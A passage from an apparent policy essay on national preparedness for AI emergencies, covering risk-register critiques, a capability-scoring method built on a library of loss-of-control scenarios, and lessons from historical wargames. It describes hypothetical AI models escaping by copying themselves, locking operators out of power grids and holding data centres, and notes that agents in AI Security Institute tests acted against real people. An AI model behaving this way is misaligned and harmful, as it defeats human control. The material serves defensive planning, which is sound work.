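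The committee also objected to the two-year horizon. Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told it, "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer." Roger Hargreaves, who ran the Cabinet Office secretariat responsible for the assessment, had defended the two years earlier in the inquiry, saying that officials could describe a risk in more detail over a short period because its direction is harder to foresee further ahead. The committee recommended five years, plus a 15-year assessment for chronic, unlikely and especially serious risks. In the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), ministers agreed with the spirit of the report. In January 2023 a minister told the Lords that the main focus was the next five years, according to Hansard's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023).

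Another complaint was that departments assessed each risk separately. Jim Hall, a professor who models infrastructure, told the committee that 40% of the electricity failures his team had simulated led to failures in other systems. In a loss-of-control scenario, an AI system that disrupted one service could quickly affect others. The 2026 register does include eight linked scenarios among its 95 risks.

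A risk can also be missing from a register altogether. When the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull erupted in 2010, the British register did not include volcanic ash. About 300 airports in 12 European countries closed, and airlines lost $1.7 billion. The committee thought poor preparation and excessive caution had led to an overreaction, which is also a danger with AI.

The Cabinet Office commissioned the second review. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience* (2023) recommended basing decisions on impact and preparedness, with less attention to likelihood, and using several scenarios for each risk. One of its examples was the British electricity system operator, which used four scenarios for the period to 2050. These differed in how fast the country cut its carbon emissions and how much society changed, and the operator used them to find network investments it was unlikely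 to regret. The Academy reports that officials adopted many of its recommendations in the 2021/22 assessment.

Both reviews recommend more scenarios, but the Lords committee also found the assessment too long to be useful. It proposed organising the document around consequences that many emergencies share, with a short list of very severe risks that need special plans.

### Influenza and terrorism

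In the 2017 public register, officials gave pandemic influenza and other emerging diseases the same likelihood score, four out of five. In the worst case for influenza, half the population would fall ill and between 20,000 and 750,000 people would die. In the worst case for an emerging disease, such as a new coronavirus, several thousand people would fall ill and up to 100 would die. In January 2023, the committee's chairman told the Lords that Covid-19 had killed some 211,000 people (Hansard, 2023), more than 2,000 times the register's highest estimate of deaths from an emerging disease.

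Officials had therefore been right that a new disease was likely, and their influenza scenario was large enough to cover the deaths that followed, but they had planned for the wrong kind of disease. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the preparations did not anticipate people spreading the virus without symptoms. Testing is especially valuable against a disease that spreads this way, and a witness told the Lords committee that Britain stopped community testing in March 2020 because it had too little capacity.

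Hargreaves told the committee there had been "absolute consensus" that a pandemic would be influenza. The New Statesman (2020) reported that even the leaked 2019 assessment rated a coronavirus outbreak as potentially less damaging than influenza. The largest pandemic exercise of those years, Exercise Cygnus, also used influenza. The rule against including similar risks can make this mistake more likely, because one scenario has to represent a whole group of similar risks. A loss-of-control plan whose only scenario was a model escaping from its developer would have the same weakness.

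In the mid-2000s the US government used a badly balanced set of 15 National Planning Scenarios to work out which capabilities the country needed. Twelve concerned terrorism, and according to Mengesha and colleagues this skewed the resulting list of capabilities. If planners count scenarios, a capability useful only against terrorism can score 12 out of 15, while one useful in all the other emergencies scores three. Each scenario may have been reasonable, but together they gave terrorism too much weight. Mengesha and colleagues add that the set still shaped the list long after the threats had changed.

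### Planning for capabilities instead

Capability-based planning starts from what a government may need to do. In the ice-storm example, hospitals need diesel whether ice, a saboteur or an AI system has cut the power, so planners can arrange deliveries without knowing which cause is most likely.

Mengesha and colleagues trace the approach to American defence planning and to RAND, where Paul Davis wrote about it in 2002. A year later Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, also at RAND, published their work on robust decision making. In this method, analysts test a plan against many possible futures, look for the ones in which it fails, and revise it. They want a plan that does acceptably well in most futures, even if another plan would do better in the most likely one. Dutch flood planners and financial regulators use related methods.

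Britain already does some of this. Officials combine the worst cases from the register into common planning assumptions, and the National Capabilities Assessment checks whether the country could respond. The assessment can reveal a missing capability only if some scenario requires it. Planners considering a power failure will ask about generators, but probably nobody will ask who could find and shut down the copies of an escaped model unless the register includes that event too.

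### A method for AI emergencies

Mengesha and colleagues, a small team at the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce research programme, tried to supply the missing scenarios. They covered four classes of threat and described each class with three yes-or-no distinctions, or axes.

| Threat class | First axis | Second axis | Third axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Concentrated or diffuse access to the AI | Tangible or intangible harm | AI has or has not begun to improve itself repeatedly |
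| Concentration of power | Intended or unintended | Legitimate or illegitimate use | Autonomous action or human approval |
| AI and biology | Intended or unintended | Legitimate or illegitimate use | Concentrated or diffuse access |
| AI and cyberattacks | Intended or unintended | Concentrated or diffuse access | Autonomous action or human approval |

Three axes with two values each give 8 combinations per class, or 32 across the four classes. The team looked for published scenarios that fitted each combination and chose the more severe where several did. They give the size of the library as 28 scenarios in one passage and 29 in another. They graded severity, S, as 1 for a national emergency, 2 for a global catastrophe and 3 for a threat to human existence. The Hugging Face intrusion would fall below 1.

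The second step is to list the capabilities, each of which pairs a function with a target. For example, "contain × deployment" means a government can cut off AI systems already in use. There are 11 possible targets, including four parts of the AI supply chain, such as computing power and models. The full list has 65 capabilities.

In the third step, raters assess each capability against each scenario with three yes-or-no questions, called gates, and two scales.

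- **Applicable (A):** does the scenario create a need for the capability?
- **Deployable (D):** could a competent government improvise it in time?
- **Necessary (N):** would the response fail without it, because nothing could replace it?
- **Effectiveness (E):** from 1, no noticeable difference, to 3, a change in the course of the crisis.
- **Externalities (X):** the harm done by using the capability, from 1, only money and effort, to 3, damage that lasts for years or falls on people whom the emergency hardly threatened.

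Raters divide each scenario into stages because timing affects the answers. They rate effectiveness, necessity and externalities at the first stage when the need exists, a well-meaning government would know about it and agree to act, and the action could reach its target. For deployability, they look ahead to the last stage before delay would make the action less effective or more harmful.

The fourth step is to apply a decision rule. A capability's score is the number of scenarios in which it meets the rule, divided by the number of scenarios considered. The team used five rules.

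| Rule | Condition for a scenario to count |
|---|---|
| No-regret | A = 1, E ≥ 2 and X ≤ 2 |
| Decisive-only | E = 3 and X ≤ 2 |
| Do-no-harm | E ≥ 2 and X = 1 |
| Load-bearing | N = 1 and E ≥ 2 |
| Worst-case | N = 1, E ≥ 2 and S = 3 |

None of the rules uses D, which indicates what planners need to build in advance. The name "no-regret" overstates what that rule guarantees, because a capability can meet it while doing significant harm (X = 2) and can score well without helping in every scenario. The paper also has a second version of the worst-case rule, called insurance, which counts global catastrophes too (S ≥ 2).

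### An invented example with two rules

Suppose a government is considering three capabilities: a lead team with the authority to coordinate the response, the power to make commercial data centres disconnect particular customers or sites, and the ability to run essential services by hand. The four scenarios and all the ratings are invented.

| Loss-of-control scenario | S | Lead team | Data-centre cut-off | Manual running |
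|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A model copies itself to rented computers in three countries | 2 | N = 0, E = 2, X = 1 | N = 1, E = 3, X = 2 | Not applicable |
| 2. Agents lock staff out of a regional power grid's controls | 1 | N = 0, E = 2, X = 1 | N = 0, E = 1, X = 2 | N = 1, E = 3, X = 1 |
| 3. Office agents at thousands of companies keep making false payments | 1 | N = 0, E = 2, X = 1 | N = 0, E = 3, X = 3 | N = 0, E = 2, X = 1 |
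| 4. A self-improving system keeps hold of several large data centres | 3 | N = 1, E = 2, X = 1 | N = 1, E = 3, X = 3 | N = 0, E = 2, X = 2 |

The cut-off does little in scenario 2 because the agents run on the grid company's own machines. In scenario 3 it works, but it also harms patients unconnected to the payments, because hospitals use the same data centres.

Under the no-regret rule, the lead team counts in all four scenarios and manual running counts in scenarios 2, 3 and 4. The cut-off counts only in scenario 1, because it has little effect in scenario 2 and does severe harm in scenarios 3 and 4. Under the insurance rule, only scenarios 1 and 4 are severe enough to matter. The cut-off is necessary in both, the lead team only in scenario 4, and manual running in neither.

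| Capability | No-regret | Insurance (S ≥ 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Lead team | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Data-centre cut-off | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Manual running | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

The cut-off ranks last under the first rule but first under the second. Under the stricter worst-case rule (S = 3), it would tie with the lead team, so even the small difference between the paper's two versions can change a priority.

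The no-regret score also doesn't distinguish useless measures from harmful ones. The cut-off would still score 1 of 4 if it were merely useless in the other three scenarios, but it would do severe harm in two of them. A government might still want the power to use the cut-off and choose not to use it in those two scenarios. It would then need safeguards against using it by mistake, and the score does not show that need.

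### Hidden weights

The method gives each of *n* scenarios a weight of 1/*n*, even though it appears to avoid probabilities by counting them equally. Whoever decides how many versions of an event to include therefore also decides how much weight that event gets.

Suppose planners add three variants of scenario 1, in which the model escapes to different countries, and give each the same ratings as scenario 1. Under the no-regret rule, the cut-off now counts in four of seven scenarios and manual running in three. This reverses their order, even though nobody has changed a rating or learned anything about the risk. The 12 terrorism scenarios affected the American list in the same way.

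Mengesha and colleagues accept this objection but argue that choosing the axes beforehand makes the bias visible and limits how many similar scenarios can enter the library. This is better than collecting whichever scenarios are popular. But the choice of axes is still a judgement, as they acknowledge, and another team could divide the subject differently. For instance, none of their axes for loss of control separates an event that people notice at once from one that stays hidden for weeks, a difference that would affect almost every part of the response.

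A planner can vary the weights to see how much they matter. In the original table, the lead team ranks first under the no-regret rule whatever the weights are, because it counts in every scenario. Manual running ranks above the cut-off unless scenario 1 has more than half of the total weight. To settle the order, experts therefore only need to judge whether, if one of the four events happens, it is more likely to be scenario 1 than one of the other three. This is still a prediction, but it is much easier to make than estimating a yearly probability for each event.

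A government cannot use such a test to decide how much to spend. The weights could all be right relative to one another even if the chance of any of the events happening were extremely small. Planners still need something like the break-even calculation to set the total budget.

### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues had time to rate only 13 of their 65 capabilities, each at most twice. They assigned the ratings themselves, without a panel of outside experts, and call the results illustrative. Rating 65 capabilities against 28 scenarios would require 1,820 judgements from one rater. They also tried having language models convert written assessments into ratings, but say that researchers would have to check such ratings against expert judgement before using them.

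Two forms of coordination, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, came near the top under every rule except the decisive-only rule. Under that rule, mobilising institutions scored 0.04, or about one scenario in 28, and containing deployed AI systems scored highest at 0.32, or about nine in 28. This is plausible, since mobilising institutions seldom ends a crisis by itself.

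Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if the order stays this stable in a full study, a government could start work before agreeing on how much risk to accept. But some of the agreement between the rules comes from the design, because the rules overlap. All five require at least partial effectiveness, and any scenario that meets the worst-case rule also meets the load-bearing one. Coordination also costs little, so the case for naming a lead department in advance hardly depends on these scores.

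In at least one loss-of-control scenario, 12 of the 13 capabilities were necessary at once. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that a single gap could make the whole response fail. If that were literally true, and each of the 12 worked 90% of the time independently of the others, the response would succeed only 28% of the time (0.9¹² ≈ 0.28).

The requirement may not be so strict. Twelve is the highest number of necessary capabilities for any scenario, not the average, and the team deliberately chose severe scenarios. Raters also counted a capability as necessary if other necessary measures depended on it, which makes long chains of necessary steps more likely. A real response might partly succeed, for instance by shutting down most of a model's copies. The finding is a good reason to look for substitutes and backups for each step, but weak evidence that an incomplete set of capabilities would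 be worthless.

The pilot also compared what the scenarios required with what a competent government could improvise.

| Threat class | Gap between need and improvisation |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | 62% |
| Concentration of power | 57% |
| AI and biology | 38% |
| AI and cyberattacks | 36% |

The lower figures for biology and cyberattacks make sense because governments already have health agencies and cyber-response teams. The percentages could change a great deal with more raters, and they describe a hypothetical competent government. To find its own gaps, a real government would have to check which staff, contracts and legal powers it has.

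The four capabilities needed only in existential scenarios were for containing computing power, models, deployed systems and infrastructure. Preparing for the worst cases might therefore require only a fairly short list of extra measures. However, only seven scenarios were existential, and the pilot left out 52 capabilities that might have added to the list.

### The British government's AI scenarios

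The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, published *AI Scenarios 2030* in June 2026. It describes five possible worlds, including "Take-off" and "Slow Burn". According to Mengesha and colleagues, it focuses more on what those worlds might be like than on what the government would need to be able to do in them.

They checked their library against the five worlds and found that every scenario could occur in at least two, sometimes in a weaker form. They conclude that the government cannot dismiss the scenarios as outside its view of the future. That is fair, but they overstate the case when they also call the resulting capabilities "no-regret" in those futures. A scenario that fits two worlds may be impossible in the other three, where money spent preparing for it would bring no benefit unless the capability had other uses. The library also fits Take-off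 much better than Slow Burn, in which most of its scenarios could not occur.

Planners could combine the two by placing one emergency in different worlds. In the power-grid scenario, they might ask how the response would change if the grid company used AI agents in one control room, and then if its suppliers, repair crews and neighbouring grids also depended on them. In the first case, the company could probably call in enough experienced staff to run the controls by hand. In the second, the neighbouring companies might need the same people on the same night.

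## What exercises and wargames can and cannot show

If those neighbouring grid companies rehearsed the scenario together, their managers might discover in an afternoon that they were all counting on the same engineers. That finding would hold whether or not an AI system ever took over a control room. The managers would learn nothing about how likely a takeover is, because the organisers had built one into the scenario.

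Games are good at exposing problems in plans. Players may find that two organisations have claimed the same resource, that officials disagree about a legal power, or that a plan depends on an assumption nobody had examined. One game is enough to reveal such a problem, and officials can check it afterwards against contracts, statutes and staff lists.

Games are poor evidence of probabilities, even when organisers repeat them. Suppose a department plays a scenario six times and nobody shuts down the wrong data centre. Even if players made that mistake in 39% of games on average, there would still be about a 5% chance of not seeing it in six games (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). That rate would also apply only to the game, where the designers chose the events and everyone knew that nothing was at stake.

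Thomas Schelling, an economist who designed crisis games for the US government, gave the best-known argument for playing them. Conversable Economist's *Thomas Schelling a person cannot draw up a list of things* (2020) quotes his observation, from a 1987 essay on wargames, that nobody, however rigorous or imaginative, can "draw up a list of things that would never occur to him". An opponent can supply some of the missing items because she pursues her own aims, whether or not the planners have considered her moves. The saboteur in the ice-storm wargame supplied one by blocking the road to the fuel depot.

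An opponent in a wargame can add only the moves she thinks of, and players who trained in the same ministry may all overlook the same ones. In a game about loss of control, a person usually has to play the AI system, so moves that no human would think of will be missing. A move that surprises the players is also not necessarily a likely one.

### The SIGMA games on Vietnam

From 1962 to 1967 the Pentagon's Joint War Games Agency ran a series of games about Vietnam called SIGMA. Each took almost 1,000 hours of work to design and run, according to *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024). The players in some games included McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, and General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force. Other games used less senior people. The players in July 1965 ranged from lieutenant colonels to major generals, with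 civilians of similar rank (Joint War Games Agency, *SIGMA II-65 Final Report*).

The archive record of the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* describes a four-day game in April 1964 with two moves and three teams of about 15 people. The game used free adjudication, meaning the organisers judged the results of each move themselves instead of applying fixed rules.

The blue teams, who played the United States, repeatedly tried and failed to bomb North Vietnam into giving up. The 1962 red team explained that it had aimed to win even if that took years, while blue seemed to want only to avoid losing. The blog A Horse of Peas (2009) quotes the soldier and historian H. R. McMaster on a game that ended after five years of fighting, with 500,000 American troops committed. The real American force reached about 540,000 in 1969.

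The Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford University, adds that the games correctly anticipated the dates when the United States would start bombing and land Marines at Da Nang. Both were American decisions, and some of the players were among the officials who made or advised on them. The games' account of how North Vietnam would respond is more impressive, because the players could not know that from their own plans.

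Schneider and Ganz stress that the findings stayed the same when the players, scenarios and rules changed, which makes it unlikely that one eccentric team produced them. But the same agency ran all the games, so an error in its view of bombing could have affected every one. LeMay and other critics complained that the games gave too little weight to airpower. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, thought the games put human emotion ahead of rational calculations of damage.

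Replaying the games could not have settled this dispute. The organisers decided what the bombing achieved, so the games could not prove that real bombing would fail. But they did show that the American strategy included no response to an enemy who absorbed the bombing and waited. Officials could then have examined that possibility separately, for instance by asking how much the enemy's war effort depended on the targets.

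Two of the players, CIA director John McCone and under-secretary of state George Ball, recorded that the games had lowered their confidence in bombing. In 1964 Ball asked the secretary of state why the government was considering air attacks that a recent wargame had shown to be ineffective. But Bundy found the conclusion "too harsh", and Schneider and Ganz have found no evidence that the results got past McNamara to President Johnson. McMaster concluded that the games had no effect on policy. Officials also did not apply many of the lessons from Hurricane Pam, a 2004 rehearsal of a hurricane striking New Orleans, and from the influenza exercises Cygnus and Crimson Contagion.

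### Limited nuclear war

Two American games led to opposite conclusions about whether a few nuclear strikes could stop a war from growing. The National Security Archive's *1974 U.S. War Game Launched 54 Nuclear Weapons in Iran* (2015) describes a memo about SCYLLA III-73, a game in which the United States used 54 nuclear weapons against a Soviet invasion of Iran. The memo expressed optimism that such limited use could send a signal and prevent a broader conflict.

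Proud Prophet, a war game that Schelling designed, began on 20 June 1983. It let officials test several nuclear strategies that the Reagan administration's advisers favoured, including demonstration strikes, limited nuclear war and attacks on the Soviet leadership. According to the best-known account, in the political scientist Paul Bracken's *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012), the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, John Vessey, took part, and the players used real war plans. NATO's limited strikes did not persuade the Soviet side to stop. It retaliated heavily, and the exchange grew until half a billion people had died in the game.

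Bracken credits the game with turning the administration away from ideas such as limited nuclear war. That may be right, but the government has released only parts of the official report, and officials had other reasons to become more cautious in 1983 and 1984, including public protest and reports of Soviet fear.

Both results can be sound if neither is a forecast. The games had different players and opponents, and each showed one way a war might go. Proud Prophet matters more for judging a strategy of limited strikes, though, because the strategy could kill hundreds of millions of people if it failed once. One believable failure is therefore a serious objection, even if another game shows that the strategy can work.

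Players were often more reluctant to use nuclear weapons than the organisers expected. In an interview in the WGBH archive, a participant in early crisis games recalls thinking it would be easy to create situations that led to the brink of nuclear war. The game he describes was meant to study the headquarters of the American bomber force, but after many games nothing much had happened there. Reid Pauly examined 26 American political-military games from the Cold War and likewise found that the country's strategic elites were mostly reluctant to use nuclear weapons.

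This evidence corrected an assumption about how quickly officials would escalate, but it does not show how they would behave in a war. A real president would be frightened, tired and perhaps misinformed, which could make escalation more likely, though knowing that real people would die could have the opposite effect.

### Repeating the same game

The scenario changed from one game to the next in the SIGMA series, but researchers can learn more about the players by keeping it the same. Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer did this with the International Crisis Wargame, which 580 people played in 115 games between 2018 and 2020. They published the results in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023).

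Each group of about five acted as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear-armed state in a crisis with a rival. The researchers varied whether a group had a cyber weapon that could disable the rival's nuclear command system and whether it was warned that its own system was vulnerable. Some groups had both the weapon and the warning, and some had neither.

Fear of being hacked did not make groups rush to use nuclear weapons first. More worryingly, confidence in a cyber weapon encouraged the groups that had one to attack the rival's nuclear forces more aggressively. To a lesser extent, a vulnerable command system encouraged groups to delegate launch authority or automate launches.

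These were tendencies, and groups with identical information still made different choices. An observer of a single game could not have known whether the cyber weapon or the five people in the room explained the decision. Even 115 games give only rough percentages, because dividing them equally among the four versions would leave about 29 games each. If half the groups in one version chose an aggressive option, the margin of error would be about 18 percentage points either way. Adding players to each group would not help much, because each group produces one decision regardless of its size.

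The players were also volunteers, not a random sample of national leaders. The results are therefore better evidence of how different information affected these groups than of how often a real cabinet would attack.

A planner could use the same design for loss of control. Half the groups might receive proof that an AI system had caused an intrusion, and the other half only the developer's suspicion that it had. If the second half took twice as long to act, officials would have a reason to decide in advance how much proof they need before acting. A single tabletop exercise could not separate the effect of the evidence from the caution of whoever chaired it.

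### Dark Winter and the spread of smallpox

Dark Winter, a two-day exercise in June 2001, simulated a smallpox attack on the United States. Twelve current and former senior officials played the National Security Council, with former senator Sam Nunn as president. *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response* (2002), from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports that terrorists in the scenario had infected 3,000 people in three shopping malls and that the council had 12 million doses of vaccine. The players met three times over 13 simulated days, and the organisers built each set of decisions into the next stage.

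The players chose to vaccinate patients' contacts and essential workers. By day 13 there were 16,000 reported cases and 1,000 deaths, and the vaccine had run out. Experts in the game warned that without more vaccine or broad containment, the epidemic could reach 3 million cases and 1 million deaths in the worst case.

The designers of Dark Winter assumed that each infected person would infect ten others, so three rounds of transmission would turn 3,000 cases into 3 million (3,000 × 10³). The designers cautioned that their assumptions were not definitive predictions, but *Dark Winter and the Spring of 1972* (Barrett, 2006) notes that the players did not know what they were.

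Other researchers thought ten was too high. Meltzer, Damon and colleagues (2001) used three in their model in *Modeling Potential Responses to Smallpox as a Bioterrorist Weapon*, and described even that as well above the historical average. *Smallpox Attack Exaggerated*, a critical Fox News commentary, quotes researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) as concluding that nobody could reliably show an average above two.

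There was also evidence for higher rates. The organisers' page, Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter*, states that patients in European outbreaks could infect 10 to 20 people, and that smallpox had never struck a population as mobile and unvaccinated as today's. Another study, reported in CIDRAP's *Early in a smallpox outbreak, each patient could infect 10 to 12*, estimated that each patient infected four to six people on average. The researchers considered figures of 10 to 20 atypical, but thought that estimates of about two had overlooked people who were already immune. In hospitals and crowded, poor communities, the rate sometimes rose to 10 or 12.

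A simple calculation shows what was at stake. It starts with 3,000 cases and assumes that nothing slows the disease.

| People infected by each case | Where the figure comes from | New cases in the third round |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Limit of the reliable evidence, according to the CDC researchers | 24,000 |
| 3 | Meltzer and colleagues' main assumption | 81,000 |
| 5 | Middle of the range of four to six | 375,000 |
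| 10 | Dark Winter | 3,000,000 |

Barrett examined the 1972 outbreak in Yugoslavia, one of the European cases behind the figure of ten. A returning pilgrim is thought to have infected 11 people, but he infected none of the 37 passengers on his bus and nobody in his household of 21. Most of the 174 infections were in Kosovo, where the government had long neglected clinics and roads. Barrett argues that the exercise took its numbers from this outbreak but ignored the conditions that produced them.

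A rate of ten new cases per existing case seems defensible for the first round, before doctors recognise the disease and while patients are infecting others in hospital, but it is much harder to defend for later rounds. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2022) describes another smallpox exercise, with leaders from both sides of the Atlantic, that used a rate of three in the first round and 0.25 in the next to allow for vaccination and other controls. At those rates, 3,000 cases would lead to 9,000 new cases and then 2,250.

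Several of Dark Winter's findings do not depend on the disputed transmission rate. Nunn's council argued with Frank Keating, the governor of Oklahoma, who was playing himself, over who could restrict movement and who should receive vaccine. The players also realized they did not understand what a quarantine would involve. Those problems would have arisen even at a transmission rate of three, although the estimate of 3 million cases would have been lower.

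A game about an escaped AI model would need a similar assumption about how quickly the model copies itself to new computers, but nobody has a historical average to base it on. Organisers could at least tell the players about the assumption afterwards and run the game again with a slower rate to see which conclusions still hold.

Participants in Dark Winter testified to Congress, and Vice President Dick Cheney and his aide Lewis Libby received a briefing on it after the attacks of 11 September 2001. According to Scahill, in *Germ Boys and Yes Men*, Libby called it dramatic but said that "we were well on this road already". Barrett reports that the briefings won support for a smallpox vaccination campaign. President Bush announced one in December 2002, but by then officials had also experienced the anthrax letters of 2001, so nobody can say how much the exercise contributed.

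Rose (2006), in *How Did the Smallpox Vaccination Program Come About?*, reports that the smallpox campaign aimed to vaccinate about 500,000 health workers, originally within 30 days. By the end of 2003, about 39,000 people had received the vaccine. The lack of a good compensation scheme and reports of heart problems after vaccination discouraged volunteers.

A game can persuade without being good evidence. Washingtonian reports that a 1998 White House game about bioterrorism so impressed President Clinton that he asked Congress for another $294 million for counterterrorism. He had recently been reading a novel about such an attack. Clinton and Cheney were ready to believe what they heard, while the officials who dismissed SIGMA already believed in bombing.

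### Millennium Challenge 2002

Organisers can also change the result during a game. In 2002, US Joint Forces Command spent about $250 million on Millennium Challenge, a three-week exercise that combined computer simulation with live forces and involved some 13,500 people. The command wanted to test new ways of fighting that relied on fast communications and precise information. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, led the red team, which represented a hostile state in the Persian Gulf.

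Van Riper knew that the blue force could intercept electronic messages, so he sent orders by motorcycle. When blue demanded his surrender, he attacked first with large numbers of cruise missiles and small boats. He sank 16 American ships in the simulation, including an aircraft carrier. The organisers then restored the fleet and continued the exercise.

The organisers later told the red team to switch on air-defence radars where the blue team could destroy them, and not to attack some of the blue team's aircraft. Van Riper gave up command of the red team in protest, and the blue team won. He complained that the organisers had scripted the exercise to confirm ideas the military command already favoured.

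The organisers had a reasonable case for restarting. Thousands of troops were waiting to practise landings, and ending the exercise in the first few days would have wasted their time. Its defenders have also argued that the simulation placed the ships unrealistically close to shore. If so, the number of ships sunk means little, but the blue team had still failed to consider that the red team might strike first and communicate without radios.

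The restart did less harm than the later restrictions, because players can learn from both halves of an interrupted game if the report separates them. Beating an opponent who was ordered to expose his defences is no evidence that the plan works. Joint Forces Command acknowledged in its own report that the organisers had restricted the red team to the point where the ending was scripted, yet it had publicly claimed that the exercise supported its ideas.

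Organisers of a loss-of-control exercise would face the same temptation. If the person playing the AI system disabled the government's communications in the first ten minutes, the organisers might well restore them so that ministers could practise the rest of the plan. They would then need to record when and why the plan had failed.

### Eligible Receiver 97

In June 1997 the Pentagon's Joint Staff tested how well the military could defend its computers. A team of hackers from the National Security Agency played a hostile state's forces. They could use only publicly available tools and information, and most of the people defending the networks did not know a test was taking place.

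Within days the team had broken into systems at the Pentagon and US Pacific Command. They could read and forge messages, so commanders could no longer be sure which orders were real. Few defenders noticed, and nobody was clearly responsible for organising a response across the department.

The real intrusions into military networks are stronger evidence than a discussion could provide. An official at a tabletop exercise can go on insisting that his network would keep intruders out, whereas a file left on the network shows that they got in. The organisers only simulated the exercise's attacks on civilian power grids and emergency telephone lines, so that part showed that such attacks were plausible.

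The government's response still took time. In February 1998 investigators found intruders in military computers and at first suspected Iraq, but the culprits were two Californian teenagers and an Israeli. Eligible Receiver had already shown that the Pentagon lacked an organisation for defending its networks, and the real intrusion made creating one harder to postpone. That December the Pentagon set up a joint task force for the job, a forerunner of US Cyber Command, which began work in 2010.

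In a similarly modest live test of an AI plan, a government might telephone a developer at three in the morning and ask it to disconnect a harmless model from a particular data centre. The test would show whether the telephone number was right, whether the person who answered had the authority to act, and how long the disconnection took, but not whether the same people could disconnect a model that was trying to prevent them.

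### The "Day After" method

RAND developed its "Day After" exercises in the early 1990s to study what the United States should do as more countries acquired nuclear weapons. The researchers wanted to turn a discussion of a future crisis into advice for the present. In each three-step exercise, participants work in small groups as advisers preparing for a meeting with the president.

1. **The crisis.** The groups receive a scenario several years in the future, in which tension is rising. They have a limited time to agree on recommendations.
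2. **The day after.** The organisers move the clock forward to a much worse situation, such as the aftermath of a nuclear attack. The groups now advise on the response.
3. **The day before.** The groups return to the present. Knowing what they lacked in the crisis, they decide which policies, equipment and agreements the government should start working on now.

In 1995 RAND adapted the method for *The Day After … in Cyberspace* and ran it six times in the first half of the year, with senior officials and people from the telecommunications and computer industries. The scenario was a confrontation with Iran in the Persian Gulf in 2000. Attacks on computers disrupted telephones, transport and finance in the United States and allied countries while the US government was trying to send troops.

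The participants had trouble establishing whether the failures were attacks and who was behind them. They also could not agree on who in government should be in charge, though many thought the White House should appoint someone as a first step. This problem had been much less visible in nuclear exercises, because the armed forces already had a chain of command for nuclear war. Two years later, Eligible Receiver exposed a similar gap on the Pentagon's own networks.

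The method moved easily from nuclear weapons to computers because its three steps do not depend on the subject, and RAND has since used it for AI. Its main weakness is the last step, because people who have spent hours imagining a disaster are likely to recommend spending money to address it. Organisers could check for this by giving the same list of options to a second group that had not been through the exercise. If only the first group wanted a new agency, the organisers would still have to work out whether the exercise had taught that group something or merely alarmed it.

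### Able Archer 83

An exercise can create danger if another country mistakes it for the real thing. In November 1983, NATO staff practised the wartime procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. According to the National Security Archive, a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents, almost nothing was left to destroy in the simulated war when the exercise ended on 11 November.

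*The 1983 War Scare* (Jones 2013) published records of the exercise, which state that nuclear strikes by Blue, representing NATO, "did not stop Orange's aggression". This outcome was part of the scenario in which staff practised their procedures, so it is not evidence of whether limited strikes would work, although it resembles the result of Proud Prophet five months earlier.

Relations between the superpowers were already very bad. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner in September, and American missiles were about to arrive in western Europe. During the exercise the Soviet Union flew more intelligence missions and put air units in East Germany and Poland on heightened readiness.

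American intelligence analysts concluded in 1984 that the Soviet leaders had not perceived a genuine danger of imminent war. The president's foreign intelligence advisory board was much more alarmed in a later review, which Jones, Blanton and Harper published in *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real*. The board wrote that relations had been on a "hair trigger". It credited an American air force general with preventing escalation when he chose, on instinct and without informed guidance, not to raise the alert level of his forces in response to the Soviet activity.

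Historians still disagree about how dangerous Able Archer 83 was. Nate Jones argues that Soviet fear was real and that the exercise could have led to war, but Vojtech Mastny and Simon Miles are sceptical. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), Miles used records from Warsaw Pact countries to argue that Soviet intelligence followed the exercise closely and understood what it was. On this view, Soviet forces raised their readiness as a precaution, and later accounts exaggerated the danger.

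Both sides accept that some Soviet forces increased their readiness, but they disagree about what the leaders in Moscow believed, which is hard to settle without fuller records of their discussions. The sceptics are probably right that nobody in Moscow was about to order an attack. But there was still a danger, because if the American general had raised his own alert, Soviet commanders would have seen American forces preparing too and might have escalated further.

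President Reagan considered the reports of Soviet alarm while his intelligence agencies were still divided over them. According to the National Security Archive (2013), he concluded that "maybe they are scared of us" and wanted to discuss it with the Soviet leaders face to face. He had learned something about his opponent from a staff training exercise, although none of its players had supplied that information.

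Organisers can reduce this danger by telling other governments about an exercise in advance and by keeping its messages off operational networks. Exercises that use real AI models also risk the agents acting against real people, as some did in the AI Security Institute's tests. Someone would need to watch the agents throughout and have the authority to stop the exercise at once, even if a minister was in the middle of a decision.

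## Why lessons from exercises often go unused

In the ice-storm tabletop exercise, the managers' finding was that four customers were counting on the same two fuel tankers. The energy department accepted a recommendation to make the supplier install a generator at the depot. The region gained a working capability only once the generator was in place, someone had started it in a drill, and the tankers could refuel during a power cut.

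A department can accept every recommendation before buying any equipment, and it can report "action" on a problem when it has only set up a committee. Capabilities also decay. A generator may not start two winters after it was bought, and the official who keeps the fuel list may have moved to another job.

In three cases, a disaster followed an exercise on much the same subject, which makes it possible to check how far officials had got.

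### Hurricane Pam and Hurricane Katrina

Much of New Orleans lies below sea level, behind levees that can trap floodwater. After Hurricane Georges narrowly missed the city in 1998, Louisiana's emergency planners began asking for federal help with a plan for a catastrophic storm. *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the US Senate's report on Katrina, describes nearly five years of delay before FEMA paid for the main work in 2004. The planners had only six weeks to prepare, so they designed an exercise in which participants would write the plan instead of testing one.

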